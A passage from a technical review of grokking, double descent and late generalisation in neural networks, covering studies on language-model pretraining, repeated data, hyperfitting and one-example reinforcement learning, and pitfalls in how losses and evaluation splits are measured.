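Other attempts to explain grokking and double descent together have similar gaps. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) attributes both to competition between memorising and generalising circuits, but it explains double descent in terms of larger models rather than longer training. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) estimates how many parameters a network effectively uses on training inputs and on new ones. In examples of both phenomena, the two estimates diverged as evaluation error fell past the point where the network fit the training data perfectly. The paper suggests that grokking may be a move into benign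 overfitting. If that is right, the network could improve late in training without forgetting anything.

### When the improvement does not last

Most runs end soon after evaluation accuracy rises, but Prakash and Martin (2026) continued past that point in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*. They trained a small fully connected network for 10 million steps on 1,000 handwritten MNIST digits, with initial weights eight times the usual size and no weight decay.

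On the digits, training accuracy was close to perfect by about step 100,000. Evaluation accuracy then rose until around step 1,000,000, before falling to about 50% while training accuracy stayed perfect. A transformer trained on modular addition also stopped generalising when training continued for long enough. Prakash and Martin call this late collapse "anti-grokking". In their summary, they describe evaluation accuracy as falling back to chance, which is too strong for the digits, where guessing would give 10%.

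Varma and colleagues produced ungrokking by reducing the training set, whereas late collapse occurred without any reduction. Rounding errors in softmax cannot explain the collapse in the digit network, because that network used squared-error loss and high-precision numbers. With a weight decay of 0.01, its accuracy fell only slightly.

Prakash and Martin looked for the cause of the collapse in the weight matrices. They shuffled the entries of each matrix, which should destroy any learned structure, and compared the result with what theory predicts for random matrices. Large outliers can survive shuffling if the individual weights are unusual, for example if their average is far from zero. The digit network had no such outliers before the collapse. At the end of training, it had an average of 7.5 in the first layer and one in the second. With weight decay, it had two in the first layer and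 one in the second.

The strongest pattern in the first layer also changed, from a smooth ring at peak accuracy to one resembling the digit 8 after the collapse. Prakash and Martin interpret this as memorisation of individual training images. If so, this network memorised in a new way after it had generalised, the reverse of the usual order. The outliers appeared at about the time accuracy fell, but that doesn't establish that they caused the fall.

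Too much weight decay can also undo the improvement. With weight decay set to 20, the modular-addition network of Doshi and colleagues reached 100% evaluation accuracy, but then its weights shrank until it was guessing on both the training and evaluation sets. This is not late collapse in the strict sense, because training accuracy was lost too. In the digit network, nothing in the training accuracy indicated the coming collapse, and a researcher who stopped at step 1,000,000 would have recorded an ordinary case of grokking.

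## Late falls in image and language models

Most of the late improvements described so far come from modular arithmetic, simulated data or specially arranged image experiments. Researchers have also reported "grokking" and similar effects in networks trained on ordinary images and text, but they don't all measure the same thing. Some report a late fall in evaluation loss. Others report a late rise in accuracy, whatever happens to the loss, or improvement at another task, such as writing readable stories, while evaluation loss gets worse.

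### Images

With ordinary images, evaluation loss has usually fallen late only in special set-ups, such as when Liu and colleagues enlarged the initial weights or Nakkiran and colleagues added wrong labels. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) likewise found that double descent during training did not occur without label noise and was stronger with 20% noise than with 10%.

Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency*, report a late gain in accuracy on the MNIST digits without either. They trained a small convolutional network for 20,000 epochs and, at a random point after epoch 5,000, began an intervention they call Orthograd. Evaluation accuracy jumped an average of 59 to 77 epochs later. In shorter runs, they intervened at epochs 50, 100 and 150 and saw no jump.

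This is weak evidence that image networks improve late under ordinary training, because the jump came only after the intervention. The network's accuracy in the short runs was also only 30 to 50%, although networks normally learn MNIST quickly. It is unclear how the intervention works. Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher describe Orthograd as adding large constants to the loss, whereas Prieto and colleagues' method of almost the same name removes part of the gradient. Adding a constant to the loss doesn't change the gradient in exact arithmetic, so any effect would have to come from rounding.

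Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk made a broader claim in 2024. Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher describe them as reporting late generalisation in networks trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and text, and as saying that the networks later also become resistant to adversarial changes to their inputs. This robustness is measured separately from accuracy on ordinary images, and it can improve after that accuracy has levelled off.

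### Why a single pass rarely brings training loss near zero

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, most models train on most of their general text data about once. The software computes the loss on each batch before it updates the weights, so on a first pass the training loss measures how well the model predicts text it has not yet trained on. The training loss therefore stays close to the evaluation loss.

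Neither can get near zero, because text is only partly predictable. Many words could follow "She opened the", and even the best possible predictor has to spread its probability over them.

A model could still have a very low loss on text it has already read if it had room to store that text. At the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured, a model with 7 billion weights could hold about 25 billion bits. A trillion tokens with an average loss of 2 nats per token contain about 2.9 trillion bits that the model can't predict, which is over 100 times as much. The model can store some passages, especially those that appear many times in the data, but not the whole training set. Its loss on the whole set therefore can't get close to zero, as the usual curve requires.

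### "Grokking" in the pretraining of a language model

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) nevertheless describe a form of grokking in pretraining. They studied ten copies of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion weights, saved at regular intervals during pretraining. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token.

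Li, Fan and Zhou acknowledge that they had to adapt the definition of grokking. They count a training passage as memorised once its average loss drops below a threshold and stays within 0.05 of its final value. They chose the thresholds so that 20 to 25% of the passages in each subject would qualify before the end of training. To test how much the choice mattered, they varied the threshold from 1.5 to 2.0. At a loss of 1.5, the model typically assigns the right token a probability of 22%, and at 2.0 a probability of 14%, so it is far from fitting these passages perfectly.

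A passage can count as memorised even before the model has read it, if it resembles text the model has already read. Li, Fan and Zhou acknowledge this and accept that other researchers might call it generalisation. It is not memorisation under the leave-one-out definition.

They also measured generalisation differently. They gave each copy a little extra training to follow instructions, then tested it on benchmark questions in mathematics, programming, common sense and chemistry. They argue that evaluation loss is a poor guide to performance on such tasks because it rewards matching a text token by token, while a correct answer can take many forms.

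Benchmark scores began to rise steadily only after many passages on the same subject had met the criterion, and mathematics and programming required many more such passages than the other two subjects. But after fitting most of the data, the model never improved on most of the benchmark questions at once. Li, Fan and Zhou conclude that grokking in this global sense does not occur in pretraining.

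They instead report "local grokking". They grouped passages by when they met the criterion and test questions by when the model began to get them consistently right, then paired groups that were similar in meaning. In the pairs they show, accuracy jumped well after the loss on the passages had levelled off. The jump is partly a result of the grouping, because each test group contains only questions that the model started to get right at the same time. The delay doesn't come from this grouping, but it does depend on how the groups were paired.

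After passages on the same subject had met the criterion, the sequences of experts that processed them became more alike, although the loss hardly changed. The average difference between these sequences correlated with benchmark accuracy at −0.93 to −0.98 in the four subjects. Each correlation used ten copies at most, so any two quantities that change steadily during training could produce one as strong. However, the difference between mathematics and programming passages did not decline steadily, so the change was not simply a general drift in the model.

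Loss on separate texts from the same subjects correlated positively with benchmark accuracy for mathematics and programming, and negatively for common sense and chemistry. The study therefore gives some evidence of late gains on other tasks, and of changes inside the model while the loss is flat, but not of a late fall in evaluation loss.

### Reading the same text many times

Training loss can get much lower when a model is trained on the same text repeatedly. Such repetition may become more common, because each year the supply of web text grows by about 3% while the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold, according to figures cited in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025).

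In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a formula for the value of repeated data. Under this formula, each further pass over the data lowers evaluation loss by less than the one before, but never raises it. Kim and colleagues note that Muennighoff's team knew of runs in which the loss did rise, and left most of them out when fitting the formula.

Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens of web text. With a standard weight decay of 0.1, the evaluation loss of a model with 300 million weights fell over the first passes through the data, but rose after too many. Even with the best number of passes for each size, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

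Much stronger weight decay did solve it. Kim and colleagues searched for the best combination of settings at each size:

| Weights in the model | Passes through the text | Weight decay | Shrinkage per step at the peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.8 | 0.24% |
| 300 million | 16 | 1.6 | 0.48% |
| 600 million | 8 | 3.2 | 0.32% |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 3.2 | 0.32% |

With these settings, larger models always did better. Evaluation loss followed the formula

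evaluation loss = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of weights in billions. Doubling the size of the model therefore roughly halves the distance to a limit of 3.43. This agrees with theoretical results for regression, in which well-chosen regularisation removes double descent in model size.

Weight decay shrinks these language models' weights two to five times as much per step as in most of Power and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. In arithmetic, it often helps to bring evaluation loss down after a long plateau, but here it keeps the loss from starting to rise, so there is no high plateau.

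Kim and colleagues also found that overfitting can be useful when several models are trained separately and their logits are averaged. For a large group of models, the best settings used more passes and less weight decay than for a single model, so each member overfitted more. The group's predictions can therefore improve even when one model's evaluation loss rises. The estimated limit on loss for such a group of 300-million-weight models was 3.27, below the 3.43 for a single model of unlimited size. They suggest that each member learns different features of the data.

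Work from 2026 also treats the rise as something to prevent. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), strong weight decay cut the estimated penalty for repetition by about 70%, but it made models worse when they were trained on their data only once. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) lowered the best achievable loss by choosing the batch size more carefully and dividing the text into training sequences differently on each pass. The best results can require too many successive training steps to be practical under a deadline.

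None of these studies gives good evidence that evaluation loss would fall again if training continued. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* reports a 100-epoch run in which the loss never came back down. But Power and colleagues' division network needed about 100,000 epochs to get close to perfect evaluation accuracy. Researchers who want the best model have little reason to train a large language model for that long past its lowest evaluation loss, so a very late fall could have gone unnoticed.

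### Better text at a higher evaluation loss

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller set of examples. With only a few thousand examples, training loss easily falls close to zero, and evaluation loss usually rises. Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* that the model may still write much better text.

They fine-tuned several models on 2,000 passages of 256 tokens each, for 20 epochs without weight decay. The models then continued openings from Wikipedia, news reports and stories by always choosing the most probable next token, a method called greedy decoding. It tends to trap language models in loops in which they repeat the same sentence. Human readers compared each continuation with the original text:

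| Model | Evaluation loss on the openings, before | After | Continuations rated at least as good as the original, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion weights | 5.5 | 6.1 | 4.9% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | 3.5 | 6.3 | 17.1% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3.6 | 6.0 | 25.6% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 3.4 | 5.5 | 34.4% | 52.4% |

The evaluation loss rose because the models became far more confident. On the full texts, the average probability that the 8-billion-weight Llama gave its top-ranked token rose from 48% to 74%. Such confidence greatly increases the loss when the actual next word is a different one. But readers see only the words the model generates, not their probabilities, and a passage can be good without matching the original.

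Fewer than 2% of the models' texts shared more than ten consecutive tokens with the fine-tuning data, so the models were not just reciting their training passages. When Carlsson and colleagues blocked them from copying longer sequences, the ratings hardly changed. These models therefore had both near-zero training loss and skills that carried over to new openings, including openings of a different kind from the training data.

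The size of the gain depends on how the original models are decoded, because they do poorly with greedy decoding. When the original 8-billion-weight Llama picked at random among its more probable tokens, readers rated 38.5% of its continuations at least as good as the original text. Its greedy score was 25.6%, so sampling alone gave most of the improvement that fine-tuning did.

In *Beyond Temperature*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether higher confidence alone could explain the effect. A temperature of about 0.59 made the original model as confident as the fine-tuned one. The share of distinct tokens in its texts stayed at about 40%, compared with 68% for the fine-tuned model. This result was almost certain in advance, because temperature scaling never changes which token is most likely.

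The comparison of rankings is more informative. The fine-tuned model's most probable token differed from the original's in roughly four out of ten cases. About 13% of the tokens it selected had ranked below tenth in the original model. Giving a fixed bonus to the 500 tokens that had gained most in rank did not reproduce the effect, so the changes in ranking must depend on the context.

Li, Ding and colleagues also tracked how often the model's top prediction differed from the actual next token in held-out text. This error rate stayed fairly stable as evaluation loss rose and the generated text became more varied. The same training run can therefore look worse by evaluation loss, unchanged by error rate, or better by the variety of its text.

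Carlsson and colleagues argue that hyperfitting is not grokking. The gains appear after a few epochs, while training loss is still approaching zero, and evaluation loss never comes back down. They also point out that they used no weight decay, but this is a weaker distinction because some networks grok without it. They concede that they cannot rule out a common cause, since they have no loss that measures the quality of generated text.

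They also fine-tuned an image generator on 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. It completed partly shown images more convincingly afterwards, though they judged this by eye.

### Learning from one mathematics problem

Accuracy can also keep rising in reinforcement learning after a model has fitted its training data. In this kind of training, the model writes its own answers, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights, which had already trained on mathematics, on a single problem.

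After training on one geometry problem, the model's accuracy on a standard set of 500 mathematics questions rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, as much as it did with 1,209 problems. Accuracy on the training problem was close to 100% before step 100, but the average score on six sets of mathematics questions rose by another 9.9 percentage points between steps 500 and 2,000. When the training problem was about wind pressure on a sail, the late gain was only 3.4 points, between steps 100 and 1,540.

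By step 1,860, the model had clearly overfitted its one training example, the sail problem. Its written solution to that problem had turned into a jumble of languages and computer code with the correct calculation mixed in. The overfitting had done little harm elsewhere. The model's answers to other problems were still readable, and it got 74% of the 500 questions right.

Training continued to have an effect because the model, though nearly perfect, still gave some wrong answers. At each step, it answered 128 copies of the problem eight times each, and the method compared the answers within each group of eight. A group in which all eight are right gives no training signal. If each answer has a 99% chance of being right, about 8% of the groups, or about ten per step, will still contain a wrong one. The researchers also added a term that rewarded varied output, and without it there was little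 improvement after about step 150.

Wang, Yang and colleagues distinguish the effect from grokking because it did not depend on weight decay. Their model, trained on the sail problem with only the reward-based part of the loss, reached 71.8% accuracy without weight decay and 71.4% with it. This does not settle whether the effect differs from grokking, because Power and colleagues' division network also improved late without weight decay.

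A better reason for distinguishing the two is that the model seems to have had most of the ability already. Before any reinforcement learning, it could usually do every step of the sail problem except the final cube root. Rewarding only varied output, not correct answers, raised its accuracy from 36.0% to 63.4%. Part of the gain came from learning to present answers in the expected format. In modular arithmetic, by contrast, the network starts with random weights and has to learn the rule during training.

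The late gain also depended on having very little data. With all 1,209 problems, training accuracy was still below its maximum after 2,000 steps, and accuracy on other problems had stopped improving by about step 1,000.

### Combining facts

The closest parallel to modular arithmetic comes from transformers that learn to combine facts. Suppose a network learns that Anna's mother is Beth and that Beth was born in Oslo. To say where Anna's mother was born, it has to connect the two facts through Beth without writing down that step. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) reports that transformers learn to do this reliably only when trained far past the point of overfitting, and that a circuit for combining facts gradually forms as they learn.

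This late gain in accuracy goes with a change in how the network computes its answers. The facts are artificial, but the paper argues that the task still captures part of pretraining, where language models have to store basic facts and also learn rules for combining them.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) questions whether the long wait contributes anything. One network was trained on few examples of combined facts and improved long after it fit its training targets, at around step 100,000. Another was trained on examples of combinations involving all the facts. Within 300,000 steps, whenever it answered a question about combined facts correctly, its middle layers had first identified the item linking them, as in the network that improved late. Both networks were equally good at applying what they had learned to new facts. In this task, the delay came from a shortage of suitable examples,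 and training past a perfect fit did not produce a better kind of reasoning.

### Does any of this matter in practice?

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that grokking and double descent are edge cases that practitioners seldom meet. Grokking mostly appears with small algorithmic datasets and weakens as the datasets grow. Attempts to find it in realistic settings had failed by mid-2025, and the examples they knew of with other kinds of data relied on greatly enlarged initial weights. Double descent does not generally appear in large studies of how language models improve with size, perhaps because ordinary regularisation removes it.

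They are also sceptical of explanations made to fit a single curve. As a parody, they counted how many of a network's weights were prime numbers after rounding. The count tracked evaluation performance in examples of both grokking and double descent, but that is no reason to train networks to have more or fewer primes. They argue that an explanation is useful only if it also predicts something beyond the curve it was made to fit.

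Xu and colleagues support part of this case. Changing the training settings can remove the delay in their ridge-regression model, so they regard grokking as a product of particular training conditions that people can avoid without new methods. They also list reports of grokking in other settings, including image classification, finding greatest common divisors and large language models. These reports weaken the claim that grokking is confined to a few toy tasks, but researchers use the term for very different measurements, as the OLMoE study illustrates.

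Normal training practice would hide late falls, which limits the sceptics' evidence. Developers usually train on most of their text only once or stop when evaluation loss is lowest, so they would not see an improvement that required much longer training. The question would matter more in practice if developers repeated scarce text more often. However, the lack of long training runs is not evidence that they would help, and the experiments on repeated text suggest that stronger weight decay would help with far less compute.

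Jeffares and van der Schaar also answer several objections to their position. One is that curiosity is reason enough for research, and they reply that most researchers in the field want their work to be useful eventually. Another is that nobody can know in advance which ideas will prove useful, and they reply that an uncertain estimate is still better than a random one. They still want researchers to study these phenomena, which they value as test cases for general theories, and they mention the numerical problems in softmax that Prieto and colleagues found while studying grokking.

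The evidence so far favours the sceptics about late falls in evaluation loss. None of the experiments on natural text described here shows evaluation loss staying high after training loss nears zero and then falling. The other late or hidden gains have more support, and they can matter in practice even if they are not grokking. For example, someone who chose among Carlsson and colleagues' models by evaluation loss alone would have rejected the ones whose writing readers preferred.

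## Measurement errors, and tests that tell the readings apart

A loss curve depends on what the network learns and on how researchers split the examples and record the losses. Mistakes in the split or the recording can create a late fall, hide one or change its apparent timing.

### Keeping mirror pairs together

The addition table modulo 97 has 97 equations of the form a + a. The other 9,312 form 4,656 mirror pairs, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3. A random split into halves separates about half of these pairs. When Tian and colleagues kept every pair on the same side of the split, there was no late fall in any of the ten runs of 150,000 epochs.

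They then separated some of the pairs again. The late improvement gradually returned as the share of pairs kept together dropped towards 70%. It was still incomplete at 70% and became clear only at 60%. Tian and colleagues relate this to coverage, the share of facts that the training set contains in at least one order, counting a + b and b + a as one fact.

| Training set | Coverage | Late improvement |
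|---|---|---|
| Random 50% of the table | 0.747 | clear |
| Random 45% | 0.695 | clear |
| 50%, with 60% of pairs kept together | 0.680 | clear |
| 50%, with 70% of pairs kept together | 0.648 | incomplete |
| Random 40% | 0.637 | incomplete |
| 50%, with all pairs kept together | 0.500 | none |

Coverage predicts the outcome better than the number of training equations does. Training on a random 40% of the table gave similar results to training on a half with 70% of its pairs kept together, although the half contains a quarter more equations.

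One possible explanation is leakage, where information about the evaluation examples reaches the network during training. Mirror pairs, such as (a, b) and (b, a), are an easily overlooked source. *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic via Position Curriculum* (2026) splits the 9,409 ordered pairs at random "to prevent pair-level memorization". No ordered pair appears in both the training and evaluation sets, but the split still puts many pairs in one set and their mirrors in the other.

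Leakage through mirror pairs alone would give an accuracy of only about 50%, so it cannot account for the whole improvement. Some networks do not even use the symmetry early on. *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023) compared a network's answers to a + b and b + a, and found that they did not reliably agree until the late improvement, even for training equations. (The network that He and colleagues studied is different, because it cannot tell the two orders apart.)

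A more direct check is to score separately the withheld equations that have no mirror image in the training set. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan did this for a one-block transformer trained on 20% of the addition table modulo 113. In all ten runs, accuracy on these equations also rose late. Final accuracy on all withheld equations was at least 99.9%. About 80% of the withheld equations had no mirror image, and the network got at most about one in 800 of these wrong.

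Late improvement can also occur when no evaluation equation has its mirror image in the training set. With modulus 61, nine of ten transformers still passed Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's test for a late rise when the mirror image of each training equation was also in the training set. *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (2024) removed one equation from each mirror pair. With modulus 53, evaluation accuracy still rose late, but only to 85%. Raising the modulus to 75, which restored the original number of equations, increased accuracy substantially, though not to 100%.

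A second possibility is that a perfectly symmetric training set blocks learning, however large it is. Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026), in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, found this in a kernel method that repeatedly fits the data and then reweights its input features. They trained it on every addition modulo 61 except the 61 equations of the form a + a, and it got all 61 wrong. When they removed one random equation from the training set, accuracy rose to 98% with one type of kernel. With another type, they had to remove about 200 equations to reach 91%. Removing equations together with their mirror images did not help.

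Exact symmetry probably does not explain the result of Tian and colleagues, though. When they kept 90% of the pairs together, the other 10% (about 466 pairs) broke the symmetry, but the late improvement still did not fully return. The transformers with modulus 61 also generalised from symmetric training sets. The best explanation is therefore that keeping pairs together left the training set with too few distinct facts. A good test would be to keep all pairs together but train on 75% of the table, which would restore the coverage of the random half.

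Tian and colleagues interpret their result geometrically. They argue that a late fall requires the weight settings that give a low loss on one half of the data to overlap only partly with those that give a low loss on the other half. This nearly restates the phenomenon, since a network on the plateau has by definition found weights that suit the training half but not the other. But the interpretation led them to predict that splitting the data differently could remove the late fall.

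The runs without a late fall also serve as a control for proposed warning signs. They too had spikes in training loss, and a few frequencies in their weights stood out slightly, so neither sign is enough to predict that a network will generalise.

### Distribution shift and near-duplicates

Leakage makes evaluation loss too low, while distribution shift, a mismatch between the training and evaluation examples, makes it higher. Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Grokking Explained* that distribution shift is the main cause of late generalisation.

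The artificial data had four classes, each made up of two subclasses, and some subclasses were deliberately given fewer training examples. In one illustration, a training set of 2,000 examples includes 416 from each ordinary subclass and 84 from each reduced one. If one subclass per class is reduced, the reduced subclasses make up 17% of the training set but half of a balanced evaluation set.

Evaluation accuracy stayed on a plateau when Carvalho and colleagues removed subclasses completely from the training set, but improved late when they put a few examples back while keeping the total number of training examples the same. In a second dataset, where each class had ten similar subclasses, accuracy improved late even for subclasses missing from the training set, presumably because the network could learn about them from similar ones.

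These experiments show that rare subclasses can contribute to a delay, but not that distribution shift is the general cause. All the networks started with weights eight times the usual size, which Liu and colleagues had shown can delay generalisation by itself. Networks trained on small sets with balanced subclasses also improved late. Carvalho and colleagues reply that a small random sample differs from its source by chance and is therefore shifted too. Almost every training set is shifted by that definition, so the explanation is little help in predicting which networks will improve late.

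Their work does give a good reason to report evaluation results by subgroup. Suppose accuracy on the common subclasses is 99% throughout, while accuracy on the rare ones rises late from 40% to 95%. If the evaluation set contains equal numbers of each, overall accuracy rises from 69.5% to 97%. A reader who saw only the average might conclude that the whole network had changed, even though its accuracy on the common subclasses stayed the same.

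Exact and near copies of training examples in the evaluation set affect the loss differently. If 20% of the evaluation examples are exact copies, the network gets them right as soon as it fits the training set, which would lower a plateau loss of 10 to about 8 and make a late fall look smaller. Near-copies, such as two crops of one photograph, can produce a late fall, because the network may fit one crop early and only later learn to treat the other the same way.

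Random splits often put near-copies of the same example in both the training and test sets. *Refnd* (2026) found that in a random split of biological sequences, 1,494 test sequences closely resembled a training sequence and 231 did not. The correlation between a neural network's predictions and the true values was 0.664 on random splits, which, according to the paper, substantially overestimates how well the network generalises.

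The usual remedy is to assign whole groups of related examples to one side of the split. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recommends splitting by a natural unit, such as the prompt, paper or code repository an example came from, and never by individual row. It also warns against splitting by a shuffle with a fixed seed, because the same seed produces a different split once the dataset grows. If researchers add data and then resume a run, some former evaluation examples may enter the training set. Evaluation loss would then drop suddenly simply because the network was training on those examples.

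### How software records the losses

The training loss in a log is often not comparable with the evaluation loss. Much software computes the loss on each batch just before updating on it and reports the average for the epoch, but measures evaluation loss only at the end. If an epoch has ten batches, and the loss starts at 2 and halves with each update, the reported average is 0.40, although the loss after the last update is 0.002. The network therefore appears to fit its data later than it does. This hardly matters when the delay is thousands of epochs, but it can matter for a language model that trains for only a few epochs.

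Dropout can also raise the reported training loss, because it is normally on in training and off in evaluation. If dropout cuts the probability of the right answer to 0.001 on one example in 1,000, it adds 0.007 to the average loss. A network with a training loss of 0.002 without dropout would then have a reported loss of 0.009. Reducing dropout later would lower the reported loss even if the weights stayed the same.

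Some logged training losses also include a penalty on the size of the weights. This total can keep falling because the weights are shrinking, even if the fit to the data stays the same. Researchers can avoid all these problems by saving the weights, switching dropout off and computing the same loss on the training and evaluation sets. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, for example, report cross-entropy without any penalty.

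Even an accurately measured training loss can look flat on a linear axis. On a plot 10 centimetres high with a scale from 0 to 5, the tenfold drop from 0.002 to 0.0002 in the run of Tian and colleagues would be about 0.04 millimetres high. A logarithmic axis makes the drop visible, but can also make it look too important, since larger logits alone could produce a drop like this.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan avoid relying on appearance by defining flatness as

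variation = highest training loss / lowest training loss − 1

They compute it from the loss at every update within a chosen period, not from a smoothed curve. For their small networks, the result was 6 to 8%. The same calculation gives 900% for the drop in Tian and colleagues' run, so the plateau in that run was flat only in accuracy and in loss plotted on a linear axis.

### Changes in the training procedure

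A sudden fall in evaluation loss may coincide with a drop in the learning rate. When batches are small, the weights fluctuate around a solution instead of settling on it. Near a minimum, the extra loss from these fluctuations is roughly proportional to the learning rate. If they add 0.1 to the loss, cutting the learning rate tenfold reduces that to about 0.01, even if the network learns nothing new.

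Averaging the weights over ten checkpoints with independent fluctuations also cuts the extra loss to about a tenth. If researchers switch from the latest weights to averaged ones partway through a plot, the loss curve drops at that point.

Researchers can test for either effect by returning to a checkpoint from just before the change and continuing with the old settings. Tian and colleagues lowered the learning rate smoothly from 0.001 to 0.0001 in their main runs. This schedule can't by itself explain the late fall, because the runs that kept mirror pairs together also used it and had no late fall. When they compared many learning rates and strengths of weight decay, they kept the learning rate constant during each run.

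### Small evaluation sets and chosen checkpoints

With 100 evaluation examples and a true accuracy of 50%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Average loss can be even less stable because a few confident errors may dominate it. If the network gives the right answer to one example a probability of one in a million, that example adds 13.8 to the total loss, or 0.138 to the average over 100 examples. If the network then learns that example, evaluation loss drops by almost 0.138. With 4,705 examples, the drop would be about 0.003.

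Modular arithmetic largely avoids this problem because the evaluation set contains every withheld equation. But the split is still random, so researchers need to test several splits to know whether a result is typical.

Picking the best checkpoint by its evaluation score biases that score upward. If true accuracy stays at 50% and a researcher measures it at 100 checkpoints, each time on 100 fresh examples, the best score will be about 62 or 63% by chance. Reusing the same examples makes the scores more alike, which reduces the bias but does not remove it. Reporting only the best checkpoint may also hide a later collapse, such as the one Prakash and Martin observed.

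Withheld examples that help choose the checkpoint can't give an independent estimate of its accuracy, so that estimate needs a third set of examples that plays no part in the choice. The same applies to warning signals that use evaluation labels. *ILDR*, for example, measures how well a network's internal responses separate the answers to withheld questions, and tests this measure as a signal for when to stop training. If a researcher uses that signal, the withheld questions help determine which network is kept.

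Researchers can also choose which period to analyse after seeing the results. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan guarded against this in their main experiment by using development runs to fix the period before training 20 new networks. For their deeper networks, they chose the period for the main analysis with a rule that used no evaluation results.

### Thresholds, short runs and single seeds

An accuracy threshold can make a smooth fall in loss look like a sudden jump, as in the linear models of Levi and colleagues. The choice of threshold also affects the measured delay. *ILDR* dates generalisation from the point where evaluation accuracy reaches 95%. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* uses thresholds of 99% for training accuracy and 98% for evaluation accuracy, because some networks stayed just above 98% for many epochs. With equal thresholds, it would have counted those networks as delayed.

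Miller and colleagues, in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, avoid depending on one noisy crossing by comparing the midpoints of their fitted S-shaped curves:

relative delay = evaluation midpoint / training midpoint − 1

Midpoints at steps 1,000 and 10,000 give a relative delay of 9. A poor fit is a sign that one number does not describe the run well, for example because accuracy rose in several stages. The method also works less well when training accuracy jumps almost at once.

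A network can fall back below an accuracy threshold after reaching it. In all 20 of Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's small networks, a few training equations became wrong again after the first perfect fit. Their two-block transformers first reached 99% evaluation accuracy with every training equation correct at each check, but training errors appeared 1,400 to 5,700 updates later. Evaluation accuracy then fell, and six of the ten runs ended below 99%.

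Stopping too early can therefore hide either a late improvement or a later decline. Likewise, the failure to generalise with mirror pairs kept together shows only that no late fall came within 150,000 epochs. Some of Varma and colleagues' networks stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before improving.

Discarding unfinished runs makes the average time too low. If three runs need 1,000, 2,000 and 50,000 epochs but training stops at 10,000, the two completed runs average 1,500 epochs, while the true average is about 17,700. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* averages memorisation and generalisation times over completed runs only, so its averages may be too low where many runs did not finish. The delay it reports is the shortest among ten seeds, which suits its purpose of finding model sizes at which every run shows a delay, but is not a typical delay.

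Results from one seed can be misleading even on a simple task. In *ILDR*, eight networks trained on multiplication modulo 97 generalised between steps 4,200 and 5,900. One competing warning signal, based on a moving average of the gradients, came before generalisation in three runs and after it in the other five. A researcher with only the first two seeds would have thought the signal gave more than 2,000 steps' warning.

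The same paper concludes from one run at each of four moduli that larger moduli take longer, but its times do not support this. The runs took 6,500 steps for modulus 43, 8,500 for 67, 3,900 for 97 and 4,500 for 113.

Averaging several runs can hide the shape of each one. If eight networks each jump from 0 to 100% accuracy at different training steps between 4,200 and 5,900, their average accuracy rises in small increments across that range and looks like gradual improvement. Plots should therefore show the individual runs as well.

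### Measurements taken at the transition

Some studies measure a network's internal structure when evaluation accuracy rises and treat the result as a property of the finished solution. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, tested this practice with the effective rank of weight matrices, defined as

effective rank = exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ)

where qᵢ is direction i's share of the matrix's total squared strength. Two equally strong directions give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give 1.4.

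Truong trained small fully connected networks on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for up to 200,000 steps, holding the overall weight norm at different levels. In the networks that later simplified, the embedding's effective rank was typically three to five times its final value when evaluation accuracy first reached 90%. On addition, the rank took a median of 18,000 steps after the transition to approach its final value, about as long as the networks had taken to reach the transition.

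The early measurement also hid differences between networks. Two networks at neighbouring norm levels had effective ranks of 46 and 48 at the transition, but by the end of training the rank was about 42 in one and 12 in the other. The network that ended at about 42 never quite reached perfect evaluation accuracy.

The overstatement was smaller in transformers, at about 1.3 to 1.5 times the final value. It also depended on the network's design. In one comparison, 87% of the total reduction in rank had happened by the transition, but only 25% had after Truong added layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal responses. The size of the error on one network therefore can't be used to predict its size on another.

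Even a value measured at the end of training might change if training continued. In some networks, effective rank stayed at about 22 after the transition and then dropped to 4 as the weight norm roughly doubled. Truong therefore recommends checking that a measurement has levelled off before treating it as final.

Truong also corrected an earlier conclusion based on too few settings. The rank correlation between the norm and the time at which the addition networks simplified was 0.95 with five norm levels but fell to 0.29 with nine. In the transformer experiments, runs with the same settings sometimes took about 1,000 steps to generalise and sometimes more than 100,000.

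The same caution applies to tests of whether a network has dropped its memorised answers, because Doshi and colleagues' regularised networks stopped reproducing the wrong labels they had memorised only after they had generalised.

### A sequence of tests

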